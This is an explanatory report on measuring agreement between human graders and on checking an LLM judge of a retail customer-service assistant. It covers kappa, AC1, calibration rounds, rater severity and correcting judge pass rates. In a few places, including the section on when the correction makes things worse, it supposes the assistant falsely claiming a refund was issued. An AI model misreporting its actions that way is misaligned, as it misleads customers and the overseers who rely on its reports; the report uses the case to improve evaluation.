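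Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For pass/fail verdicts, the term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two graders' pass rates. It can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as the verdicts become more one-sided. In Case A, the chance term is 0.499 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. In Case B, the chance term is 0.156 and AC1 is 0.82. AC1 is therefore higher in Case B, where the graders had one failure in common, than in Case A, where they had 40.

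AC1 has experimental support. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right and could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. They resampled the answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgments and compared seven coefficients with true reliability, the agreement left after subtracting what came from guessing. Raw agreement tracked true reliability best, although it was 13 points too high on average. AC1 tracked it second best and came closest to its actual value. Kappa and alpha did worst and were more than 31 points too low. When the right answers went from an even split to a 99-to-1 split, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04 while true reliability barely changed.

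This is good evidence that a low kappa doesn't prove the graders were careless. It is weaker evidence for relying on AC1, because the experiment weights every item equally. In a session with a 99-to-1 split, two people can both miss the rare item and barely lower their reliability, but the retailer pays its graders largely to find that item. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments on AI harms, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side. For a criterion that the assistant rarely fails, the retailer could do the same and add agreement on failures, or print the two-by-two table.

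### What counts as good agreement

The most common labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Klaus Krippendorff's stricter standards come from content analysis, where researchers code texts such as news reports and draw conclusions from the codes. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.80, but accepts values down to 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The graders in Case A, at 0.70, therefore have "substantial" agreement by Landis and Koch's labels, but by Krippendorff's standards their agreement is only good enough for tentative conclusions.

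Neither set of cut-offs follows from a calculation. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged theirs were arbitrary, though they thought the scale would be useful in practice. The labels also fit badly with other coefficients. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of how clinicians diagnose personality disorders, one pair's verdicts had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1. *RupeeBias* (2026), which checked translations that its validators nearly always accepted, replaced kappa with a coefficient that depends only on raw agreement and the number of categories, but still called the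 results "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. AC1 for Case B would also be "almost perfect" on that scale.

Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, suggest basing the threshold for agreement on how much error a team can tolerate. They took 300 time measurements that three experts had made from video, and simulated 4,900 evaluators with different amounts of systematic and random error. The simulation shows how the level of agreement relates to the size of the evaluators' errors.

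The retailer can apply the idea without a simulation by setting a separate agreement threshold for each use of the verdicts. The graders in Case B differ by one point on the overall pass rate, so their disagreements hardly matter if the retailer only wants to report that rate. The same graders are useless if it wants a list of conversations to repair, or labels for checking an LLM judge item by item.

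### How many items, and why each criterion needs its own figure

A kappa from 100 conversations is an estimate, and another 100 would give a different one. In Case A, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.84 by the usual large-sample formula. That range extends from "moderate" to "almost perfect", so 100 conversations are too few to tell which label applies. The margin is about 0.14 on either side, and would be about 0.20 with 50 conversations and 0.10 with 200, because halving the margin takes four times as many conversations.

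In Case B the interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.26, and the formula is rough because the estimate depends heavily on the single shared failure. The number of failures matters more than the number of conversations. If one conversation in 20 fails, a random sample of 100 will contain about five failures, and the retailer would need around 600 conversations to see 30 failures.

Published sample-size tables often give only the number of items needed to show that kappa exceeds a set value. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, took its sample size of 59 from such a table. Under the table's assumptions, 59 items gave a 90 percent chance of showing that kappa was better than 0.50, but they may not be enough to tell a kappa of 0.65 from one of 0.80. For the retailer, 100 random conversations per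 criterion are a sensible start, with more if the interval is too wide to support a decision.

A team can calculate a confidence interval without a variance formula by bootstrapping. It draws 100 conversations at random from its 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Piccioli and colleagues did this for their extraction scores and resampled whole rulings, because issues from the same ruling are related. If the retailer grades individual turns, it should likewise resample whole conversations. Bootstrapping is particularly useful with three or more graders, because a variance formula built into common software such as SPSS is not valid for confidence intervals, as Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*.

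Each criterion needs its own kappa because pooling verdicts across criteria can inflate it. Suppose the assistant almost never claims an action it did not take, and almost never acknowledges the customer's trouble. Two graders know this, so each passes 90 percent of replies on the first criterion and 10 percent on the second, choosing the replies at random. On each criterion they agree 82 percent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. If the team pools the verdicts, each grader's overall pass rate is 50 percent, chance agreement drops to 50 percent, and kappa rises to 0.64. The pooled kappa is higher only because both graders know that one criterion is easier to meet than the other.

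The same caution applies within a criterion if graders can also choose "cannot tell". *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking the kappa of each category, because a good overall kappa can hide a category that graders use inconsistently.

### Perfect agreement on a wrong reading

The retailer's policy counts 30 days from delivery, but suppose both graders believe it counts from the order date. A customer ordered her kettle on February 28 and received it on March 3, so they fail the correct reply, "April 2", and pass any reply that says "March 30". If they make the same mistake for every customer, raw agreement is 100 percent, and kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 1. The graders are still wrong whenever the choice of start date changes the verdict, and a larger sample would make the team more confident without exposing the error.

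Like the graders who both favored longer replies, these two are reliable but not valid, and no agreement coefficient can show that they aren't valid. James adds that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share a bias. People can also agree on a wrong answer without sharing any misunderstanding. On the hardest screens in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where the two longest bars differed by one pixel, both raters gave the same wrong answer in about 19 percent of pairs, which was more than a third of all their agreements.

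The retailer can protect itself by mixing in a few conversations that the owner of the returns policy has already graded. Ten cases in which the order and delivery dates lead to different deadlines would expose the mistake on the first day. This works for criteria that have a right answer but helps less with tone, where the policy owner's verdict is another opinion.

### A sample made up only of hard cases

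Low agreement can also mislead, by making a rubric look worse than it is. Suppose a team leader collects 100 conversations that people have argued about, such as one in which the assistant explained the returns form but did not issue the refund. Two graders both pass 30, both fail 30 and disagree on 40. Kappa is 0.20, and the leader concludes that the rubric has failed.

But perhaps only one ordinary conversation in ten is this hard. A sample of 1,000 would then contain 100 hard conversations, with grades divided as before, and 900 clear ones. Say the graders both pass 711 of the clear ones, both fail 171 and disagree on 18. Over all 1,000, they agree on 94.2 percent and kappa is 0.84, although only the sample has changed and the graders and rubric are the same.

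The bar experiment shows the same effect. As the difference in length shrank from eight pixels to one, average kappa fell from 0.48 to 0.02. True reliability also fell, from 0.82 to 0.14, so kappa was low because people really were guessing. They guessed because the bars were hard to tell apart, and the same people did well when the difference was larger.

A sample of hard cases is worth grading because it shows where the rubric needs a ruling, but it can't be used to estimate agreement on everyday conversations. For that, the retailer can either grade a random sample or grade hard and ordinary conversations separately and combine the results in their real proportions, as in the calculation above. It should publish the figure for hard cases alongside the overall one, since an overall agreement of 0.84 would not be very reassuring if two versions of the assistant differed only on the hard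 cases. Including a few clear conversations in every batch also helps to explain a low score. If the graders agree on those, the borderline cases are the likely cause. If they disagree even on a reply that gives the wrong date, the problem is the rubric or how they read it.

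## Training graders to a common standard, and the disagreement that remains

Suppose the retailer's two graders have a kappa of 0.45 on "Settles the customer's request". That is too low for their labels to serve as a standard. The graders may read the criterion differently, one of them may be careless, or the conversations may lack facts that both of them need. A calibration round is a procedure for identifying the cause, which can't be determined from kappa.

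### A calibration round

1. The team picks about 40 conversations. Most are random, around ten are borderline, and a few have a verdict that the owner of the returns policy has already settled and kept sealed.
2. Each grader works alone, without seeing the other's verdicts or knowing which version of the assistant wrote the replies, and adds a one-sentence reason to every verdict.
3. Before anyone talks, the team computes agreement for each criterion.
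4. The graders meet and go through the splits. Each reads out the reason she wrote at the time, starting with the most junior.
5. For each split, the team decides whether the fault lies with the rubric, the item or the grader.
6. The team revises whatever was at fault. A change to the rubric gets a new version number.
7. The graders repeat the exercise on fresh conversations.
8. In later weeks, the team mixes some old conversations into new batches to check for drift, a gradual change in how a grader applies the rubric.

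*Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models with an appendix on expert annotation, attributes the value of such a process to the order of its steps, not to any single step. Experts grade before they discuss, and after the full-scale round they reconcile only selected items. The report also recommends screening the draft guideline against a checklist first, since experts' time is too expensive to spend finding obvious gaps.

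For step 8, the direction of the changes is as informative as their number. Suppose a grader regrades 20 old conversations and changes six verdicts. If three go each way, she is inconsistent. If all six go from fail to pass, she has probably become more lenient, because six changes would all go in the same direction by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

### One split over a returned kettle

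A customer writes, "I sent the kettle back last Monday. Where's my refund?" The assistant replies, "We issue refunds once the parcel reaches our warehouse. You'll get an email when it does." Two graders judge the reply on the criterion "Settles the customer's request." The first passes it and notes, "Answers her question, nothing more to do." The second fails it and notes, "Never checked whether the parcel had arrived."

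The team first checks whether a grader made a mistake. The transcript contains no parcel lookup, so the second grader read it correctly. If she had missed one, someone could have shown her the line and left the rubric unchanged.

The team next checks whether the item itself caused the disagreement. The graders' copy of the conversation did not include the warehouse log. One grader assumed that the parcel was still on its way, and the other thought it might have arrived. Both should have answered "cannot tell", but neither noticed that anything was missing. The log shows that the parcel had arrived two days earlier and that the assistant could have issued the refund at once. After reading it, both graders fail the reply. The team will attach the log to every conversation about a returned parcel.

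Then the team leader asks what the verdict would be if the parcel really had been on a truck. The graders split again, even though they are now working from the same facts. Their rubric counts a request as settled when the customer has what the policy allows or understands that she will get nothing. It doesn't cover this customer, who will get her money, but not today. The owner of the returns policy rules that such a reply passes if the assistant checked the parcel and told the customer when to expect the money. The ruling goes into the rubric with its reason, and the graders move on to 40 new conversations.

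### What a rise in agreement proves

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a real round of this kind. Two annotators labeled 120 episodes from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, after practicing on one episode from outside the sample and freezing their guideline. On one question they agreed only 65.0 percent of the time. As planned for such a case, they held one meeting about the criteria and revised the guideline. Agreement rose to 74.2 percent, with a kappa of 0.306 and an AC1 of 0.595, so about a quarter of the disagreement was gone. The annotators ran no further rounds to reach a target, and settled the 80 verdicts still in dispute by reviewing the evidence together.

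Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* recommends having experts label 30 to 50 samples, then revising the rubric and repeating the process until kappa reaches at least 0.61. A team can reach that target by luck. Suppose two graders each pass half of the conversations and agree on 75 percent, so their true kappa is 0.50. A fresh sample of 50 will give a kappa of 0.61 or more about 16 percent of the time. If the team runs five rounds and its revisions don't improve agreement, it still has a 59 percent chance of reaching the target at least once. A team that still wants to use the target should confirm its result on a new, larger sample.

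Regrading the same conversations after a discussion is even weaker evidence, since graders remember what they decided. Even without a discussion, a second look increases agreement. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators revised their own or a colleague's earlier answers, and Krippendorff's alpha on one task rose from 0.685 to 0.731. Some of that rise probably came from fixing mistakes, because the revised answers were also more accurate. But a retailer that sees the same rise after a calibration meeting can't attribute it to the new rubric.

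Fresh conversations solve this problem, but the two graders may still have reached an understanding in the meeting that they never wrote into the document. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisors, checked for this. After two annotators had refined the guideline through repeated pilots, two others who had taken no part labeled 10 percent of the data. The newcomers' agreement was 0.9 on the logic score and 0.78 on the realism score, so the written guideline seems to have conveyed most of the standard. The retailer should run the same check before it hires more graders.

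Graders will still disagree on some items after training, which may be because the items are hard or because the guideline is unclear. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) attributes the remaining disagreement to boundary cases. Its team refined a guideline on about 50 pilot samples and then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1 percent of items, which the paper takes as a sign that the guideline was clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4 percent of the time. A more convincing test would be to write a ruling for one type of disagreement and see whether that type becomes rarer.

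### What training has achieved in older fields

Employers have long trained managers to rate their staff, and psychologists have tested which training works. The most successful kind is frame-of-reference training. A trainer explains each dimension and describes behavior at each level. The trainees then rate practice cases, and the trainer explains why their ratings differ from experts' scores. This resembles a calibration round, except that the experts set the standard beforehand and the trainees can't change it.

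*Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, compared frame-of-reference training with three other methods, such as warning raters about common errors. It measured effects on accuracy and on the errors of leniency and halo (letting one impression color every score). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with over four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, meaning closer to the experts' scores.

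Training improved some measures of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in Borman's differential accuracy, which uses correlations to test whether a rater orders people on each dimension as the experts do. A rater who marks everyone one point too low can still get a perfect score on this measure, so training may teach graders to tell better work from worse without giving them the same pass mark.

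Training graders does not always work. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a study of surgical assessments, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then assessed trainees' suturing and knot tying, and the training had no significant effect. With so few raters, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Essay raters are a closer parallel to the retailer's graders, since both read text and apply a written scale. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) studied 16 raters of an English placement exam at UCLA, half of them experienced. They scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed this gap and made most raters more consistent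 with themselves, but they still differed significantly in how strict they were. Cushing Weigle concludes that training is better at making each rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give identical scores.

Very short training did little to help people recognize AI-written text in an early study, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a model. Without training, the workers were right 49.9 percent of the time about GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, which is no better than chance. Their explanations mentioned form about twice as often as content, and they disagreed about whether spelling errors suggested a human author or a machine.

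The team then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new people: extra instructions, three practice texts with the answers explained, and three pairs of human and machine texts. The practice texts worked best, raising accuracy to 55 percent. The gain was significant overall, but not within any of the three types of text. The participants never discussed their verdicts or regraded anything, so the experiment did not test calibration. Many of the texts may also have contained no usable clue, in which case no training could have helped. The retailer's graders have an easier task, because the correct deadline is in the order record.

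### Strict and lenient graders

If training leaves differences in strictness, a team can measure them and correct for them. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each item and the severity of each grader together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) writes it as follows for ratings on a scale:

log [P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

P(c) is the probability that a grader gives level c, and P(c + 1) is the probability of the next level up. θ is the item's quality, ρ is the grader's severity, δ is the dimension's difficulty, and τ is how hard it is to move from level c to the next. The results are in logits, the logarithms of odds.

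When the only grades are pass and fail, the formula gives the log odds of a pass. Suppose θ − δ − τ is 1 for a conversation. A lenient grader with a severity of −0.5 passes it with log odds of 1.5, or 82 percent of the time. A strict grader with a severity of 0.8 passes it with log odds of 0.2, or 55 percent of the time. If the strict grader graded most of the new version's conversations, that version would look worse than it is. The model can correct for this only if the graders have some conversations in common, because otherwise a low pass rate could come from either a strict grader or a bad batch of conversations.

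Differences in real testing programs can be much larger. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) studied 29 raters of the writing section of a German test for foreign university applicants. The raters were experienced language teachers whom the testing program had licensed, trained and monitored, but their severities still covered 4.26 logits, about a third of the range of the 1,359 examinees' abilities. For an essay on the border between two grades, if the strictest rater would give the higher grade 11 percent of the time, the most lenient would give it 89 percent of the time.

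Eckes also reports earlier work in which such differences persisted for three years, and quotes the language-testing scholar Tim McNamara's advice to aim for raters who are consistent with themselves, accept stable differences between them as "a fact of life" and compensate for those differences. This is sensible for an exam with thousands of candidates, but it has two limits for the retailer. First, a grader's severity can vary by criterion. The German raters were much less consistent across criteria than across examinees, so a grader who is strict about tone may be lenient about deadlines. Second, the correction adjusts everyone toward the average grader, so if all the graders are too lenient about false claims of a refund, the corrected scores will still be too high.

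Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the same model to nine LLMs that labeled hate speech and found that the LLMs differed systematically from human raters in severity.

### Where 186 physicians disagreed

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyzed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Each case was one criterion applied to one reply, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Since 77 percent of the verdicts were passes, that corresponds to an alpha of only about 0.4.

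In the study, the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in verdicts, so hardly any of it came from some physicians being generally stricter than others. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent was unexplained. Removing the verdicts of the seven most extreme physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

The remaining 81.8 percent of the variance includes real differences between good and bad replies as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the particular reply. The study treats it largely as disagreement. The two can be roughly separated using how often physicians disagree. If two physicians disagree on about 22 percent of cases, differences of opinion about the same case make up around 60 percent of the total variance. Differences between replies that physicians agree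 on make up a little over 20 percent, in addition to the criterion's share.

General strictness mattered much less among the physicians than among the German essay raters. Yes/no verdicts on narrow criteria may leave less room for it than four-level essay grades, although nobody has tested that explanation on these data. In a team with a similar pattern, telling strict graders to be more lenient would help little. Graders could still benefit from training on particular types of case, because the unexplained disagreement includes physicians reading the same criterion differently in a specific situation.

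The study's most useful result concerns the conversations themselves. A separate group process among physicians had tagged some of them by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by about 2.5, while real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. One plausible reason is that physicians know a good reply to an open medical question admits the uncertainty. But when a patient leaves out age or symptoms, each physician has to guess them, and their guesses may differ.

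This is a reason to repair test items before retraining graders. At the retailer, a customer may write "I want to send it back" without an order number. Some graders will expect the assistant to ask for one, and others will accept a general explanation of the policy. The team can add the order number to the test case or write a ruling that the assistant must ask for it. But the team should not clarify every vague message, because real customers send them and the assistant has to handle them.

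The tags explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreements would remain even if every conversation were complete. The comparison is also observational, and conversations with missing context may differ in other ways, such as which criteria apply to them. Finally, the patient never mentioned the missing facts, whereas a warehouse log can exist but be missing from the graders' copy, so the two problems are similar but not the same.

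The study offers only limited evidence that rewriting the criteria is a less promising way to reduce disagreement. The criterion explained 15.8 percent of the variation in whether a reply passed, but only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed about it. However, all 34 criteria were consensus criteria from the same benchmark, so the study could not compare them with one as vague as "The reply is helpful."

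No physician graded the same case twice, so the study cannot separate a physician's stable reading of a case from a judgment that would change on another occasion. The difference matters for training because a ruling on how to grade a case can change a stable reading but will not make an inconsistent grader consistent. Such inconsistency can be large in medicine. In research the study cites, pathologists who diagnosed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

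HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. On the same measure, physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. The model therefore agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, so a better model has little room to raise the score.

### Mistakes, gaps and differences of values

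A customer asks for a refund on day 31, one day late because she was in the hospital. The assistant politely explains the policy and refuses. One grader passes the reply because it follows the rules. The other thinks a decent shop would have referred her to a member of staff. Neither grader has overlooked anything, and more logs would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how the retailer should treat people.

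In a calibration meeting, splits of this sort can look much like the others, but they respond differently to discussion:

| Source of the split | What happens in the meeting | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A grader's mistake | She changes her verdict once someone points to the line she missed | Correct the label, and retrain her if it keeps happening |
| A gap in the record or the rubric | Each grader can see how the other reached her verdict | Add the missing fact or a ruling |
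| A difference of values | The graders share the facts and the reading, and still disagree | Let the owner of the policy decide, or keep both verdicts |

A single grader may also think that a pass and a fail are both reasonable, depending on how she reads the criterion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most grading forms hide it by making her choose one verdict. The alternative is a response set, in which she marks every verdict she finds reasonable.

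Forcing a choice between pass and fail can make the wrong LLM judge look best. Say the retailer has 100 replies, of which 60 clearly pass, 20 clearly fail and 20 could reasonably go either way. Given the option, both the graders and Judge A would mark those last 20 as ambiguous. When they have to choose, the graders pass them and Judge A fails them, so Judge A matches the graders on 80 replies. Judge B would pass all 20 even if it could mark them as ambiguous. It also gets five of the clear replies wrong, but it matches the graders on 95, so the retailer would pick it.

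Now suppose the retailer wants staff to review every reply that could reasonably count as a failure. According to the graders' response sets, there are 40 such replies. If Judge A is allowed to mark both verdicts, it flags the same 40. Judge B misses all 20 ambiguous replies and makes its five other errors, so it is right about only 75 of the 100 replies.

Guerdan and colleagues tested for this effect with eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a text was toxic or factually consistent. When they had to choose, the models settled ambiguous items in widely different ways. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small second to last when the team measured agreement with forced choices. When the team used response sets instead, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with the human decisions.

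The main weakness of this experiment is that the human response sets were simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the team tried a range of assumptions about how often a person who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other. The 30 percent loss occurred under some of those assumptions, and nobody yet knows how large it would be with real graders. The models are also old. But the underlying problem does not depend on the simulation or the age of the models. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal the response sets unless the form gives every combination of verdicts its own option.

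The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Graders could overuse it on hard cases, just as they could overuse "cannot tell". To prevent this, the retailer can make "both reasonable" a separate verdict and require graders to write down the two readings. Graders will then use it less casually, and their notes will show where the rubric needs to be clarified. A team that already has a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for a small part of that set. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

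### One expert, a consensus or the whole spread

*AI Evals* recommends that a team start with a "benevolent dictator", one domain expert who understands the users and has the final word on quality. One grader is cheaper and faster than several, and if she is responsible for the returns policy, she also has the authority to decide what the 30-day limit is for. However, her blind spots become the standard, and with no second grader to disagree with her, the labels look consistent however arbitrary they are.

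Chrome for Developers warns that a judge will inherit a single expert's biases, and suggests that the expert relabel a random 10 percent of the items a week later without seeing her first answers. This is a good idea, but 10 percent of 50 items is only five, which is too few. An expert who repeats her own verdict only 80 percent of the time would still match herself on all five about a third of the time. Relabeling 30 items would be a fairer test.

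A panel exposes disagreement, and the guide calls three or more experts the gold standard because an odd number can settle every pass/fail verdict by majority. If three graders are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all count the 30 days from the wrong date, voting won't correct the error. A majority verdict also hides whether the graders were unanimous or split two to one, and on a question of values the outvoted grader hasn't made a mistake.

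The third option is to keep every verdict and report, say, that seven of ten graders found a reply polite. This is the most honest way to treat tone, because customers differ too, but it takes more graders than most teams expect. If 70 percent of people would pass a reply, three graders will all agree 37 percent of the time, which hides the disagreement from the team. Someone also has to decide how much disagreement to accept. The retailer might hold back a reply if three graders in ten find it rude, or only if half of them do.

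The best arrangement for the retailer is to have two or more graders work alone, then have the policy owner rule on their disagreements about deadlines, refunds and what counts as settled. She keeps the final say, and she learns from the disagreements about questions she might never have considered. For tone, the team keeps the graders' differing judgments on a sample of replies and doesn't try to make them agree.

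### Whether discussion finds the right reading

A label agreed in a meeting doesn't show whether people agreed because someone pointed to a fact or because the returns manager spoke first and nobody wanted to contradict him.

The sealed verdicts from the first step of the calibration round can separate the two. Suppose a new grader and the manager disagree on 12 of those conversations, and she adopts his verdict every time. If the sealed verdict matches his in eight cases and hers in four, the discussion corrected eight labels and made four wrong. Deferring to him was reasonable on average, since he was right more often, but a discussion based on evidence would have kept some of her four correct labels.

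*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses an outside standard in a similar way. Seven annotators graded a calibration set independently, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then graded independently again. The team compared each annotator with three experts in both rounds, so it could see whether the workshop had moved annotators toward the experts or only toward one another. A retailer that copies this design should use new conversations in the second round, so that nobody scores well by remembering the workshop.

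Questions of tone have no correct answer set in advance, so to test whether a discussion changed the graders' minds, the team can ask them to vote privately afterward and give them fresh conversations of the same kind a week later. If the graders agreed in the meeting but disagree as often as before when working alone, they gave in without changing their minds. The team should also keep every verdict from before the discussion, because once the agreed labels overwrite them, nobody can check who changed their verdict or why.

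## Checking an LLM judge against human labels

Once its graders interpret the rubric the same way, the retailer can use their verdicts as reference labels and measure how often an LLM judge agrees with them. Suppose it has 300 labeled replies. If the team tunes the judge's prompt on all 300 and then reports agreement on those same replies, the figure will be too high, because the team picked the prompt for doing well on them. For example, if a team tries 20 prompts on 50 replies, each prompt has a true accuracy of 85 percent, and the prompts make their mistakes independently, the best one will score about 94 percent on average. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

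The remedy is to keep some of the labels away from the tuning:

1. Before anyone writes a prompt, the team splits the labeled replies at random, for example into 100 for tuning and 200 for the report. Replies from one conversation stay together, since they resemble each other.
2. It tunes the prompt on the first part only. Any graded examples in the prompt come from that part too.
3. It freezes the prompt, the model version and the settings, and runs the judge on the second part.
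4. It reports the result for each criterion separately, with the number of good and bad replies behind it.
5. Next to each result, it reports how well the graders agreed with one another on the same replies before they discussed them.

If the result is disappointing and the team changes the prompt, the 200 replies become tuning data, and the team needs new ones for the next report.

The comparison in step 5 is easy to get wrong because an average of several graders is a steadier target than any one of them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters per item, on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On one criterion, the judges' scores correlated at 0.418 with single raters, while the raters correlated at 0.474 with one another. The judges' correlation with the average of the three raters was 0.519,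 which could make them appear to outperform the raters. If the retailer compares its graders one to one, it should compare the judge with one grader at a time too.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose 100 of the held-out replies concern a refund deadline, and the judge's verdicts compare with the human labels like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 81 | 4 | 85 |
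| People fail | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The judge agrees with the labels on 90 replies, but one that passed everything would agree on 85. Two other numbers are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 81 of 85, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 9 of 15, or 0.60. (Some papers call the bad reply the "positive" case, as a medical test does with disease, and then the two names trade places.)

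This judge rarely flags a good reply, but it misses four in ten wrong deadlines. That may be tolerable for tracking a trend, but it makes the judge useless for blocking a release. Some of the disagreements may not be the judge's errors, because when graders must choose between two reasonable verdicts, a sound judge can disagree with their label, so it is worth reading all ten before blaming the judge.

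### Correcting the pass rate

If the two rates are known, a team can work back from what the judge reports to what people would have said. Write θ for the true share of good replies. The judge passes most of the good ones and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

reported = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (reported + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

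Suppose the judge now scores 2,000 replies from the weeks after the holidays and passes 80 percent. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 73 percent. Epidemiologists have used the same formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and criticizes most evaluations for reporting the raw pass rate without a margin of error.

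The margin of error is large here because the specificity was estimated from only 15 replies. A 95 percent interval for 9 out of 15 runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.80. The corrected pass rate is about 51 percent at the low end of that interval and 80 percent at the high end. This range reflects uncertainty in only one of the three inputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends intervals that account for uncertainty from both the labeled replies and the newly scored ones.

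Labeling more good replies would hardly help. With 90 bad replies, of which the judge caught 54, the interval for specificity would narrow to about 0.50 to 0.70 and the corrected rate to between 66 and 77 percent. At the failure rate in the table, finding 90 bad replies means labeling 600. Labeling extra replies that the judge failed would find bad ones faster, but it would push the measured specificity toward 1, because every bad reply found this way is one the judge caught. Replies that customers complained about are a better source, though they will overrepresent the errors customers notice.

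If this judge passed only 30 percent of a batch, the formula would give a negative corrected rate, which means that at least one of the inputs is wrong for that batch. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad replies at the same rate. The denominator is then zero, and no correction can recover the true pass rate from the judge's verdicts.

### When the correction makes things worse

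The formula accounts for a change in the mix of good and bad replies. It assumes that the judge still catches the same share of the bad ones, which is a strong assumption when the product changes.

Suppose a new version of the assistant has the same true pass rate, 73 percent, but half of its bad replies now contain a new error, a false claim that a refund has gone out. The judge cannot see the refund log and passes all of these replies, so its specificity drops from 0.60 to 0.30. The judge reports a pass rate of 88 percent, and the retailer also gets 88 percent after applying the old correction. The assistant seems to have improved by 8 points on the raw scores and by 15 on the corrected ones, although it hasn't improved. The corrected gain is larger because the correction divides every difference in the raw scores by 0.55, including differences caused by a change in the judge's accuracy.

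*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several systems by default; a team that does so has to justify it. The paper's checklist includes sensitivity, specificity and their sum minus 1, each with an interval. For comparisons, it also includes the difference between the systems in that sum minus 1. If the difference is clear, the shared correction is not defensible. When two systems are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the worse one look better. The retailer should therefore label some replies from each version before it announces that one is better.

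Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires fewer assumptions. People label a random sample of the replies that the judge is scoring. The team takes the judge's average score over all the replies and adds a correction, which is the average human score minus the judge's average score on the sample. For instance, if the judge passes 80 percent of 2,000 replies, and graders pass 73 of a sample of 100 while the judge passes 80 of the same 100, the estimate is 80 percent minus 7 points, or 73 percent. This doesn't assume that last month's error rates still hold. However, the 7-point correction can't be carried over to another batch. If only half the replies were good, for example, the same judge would overstate the pass rate by 17.5 points.

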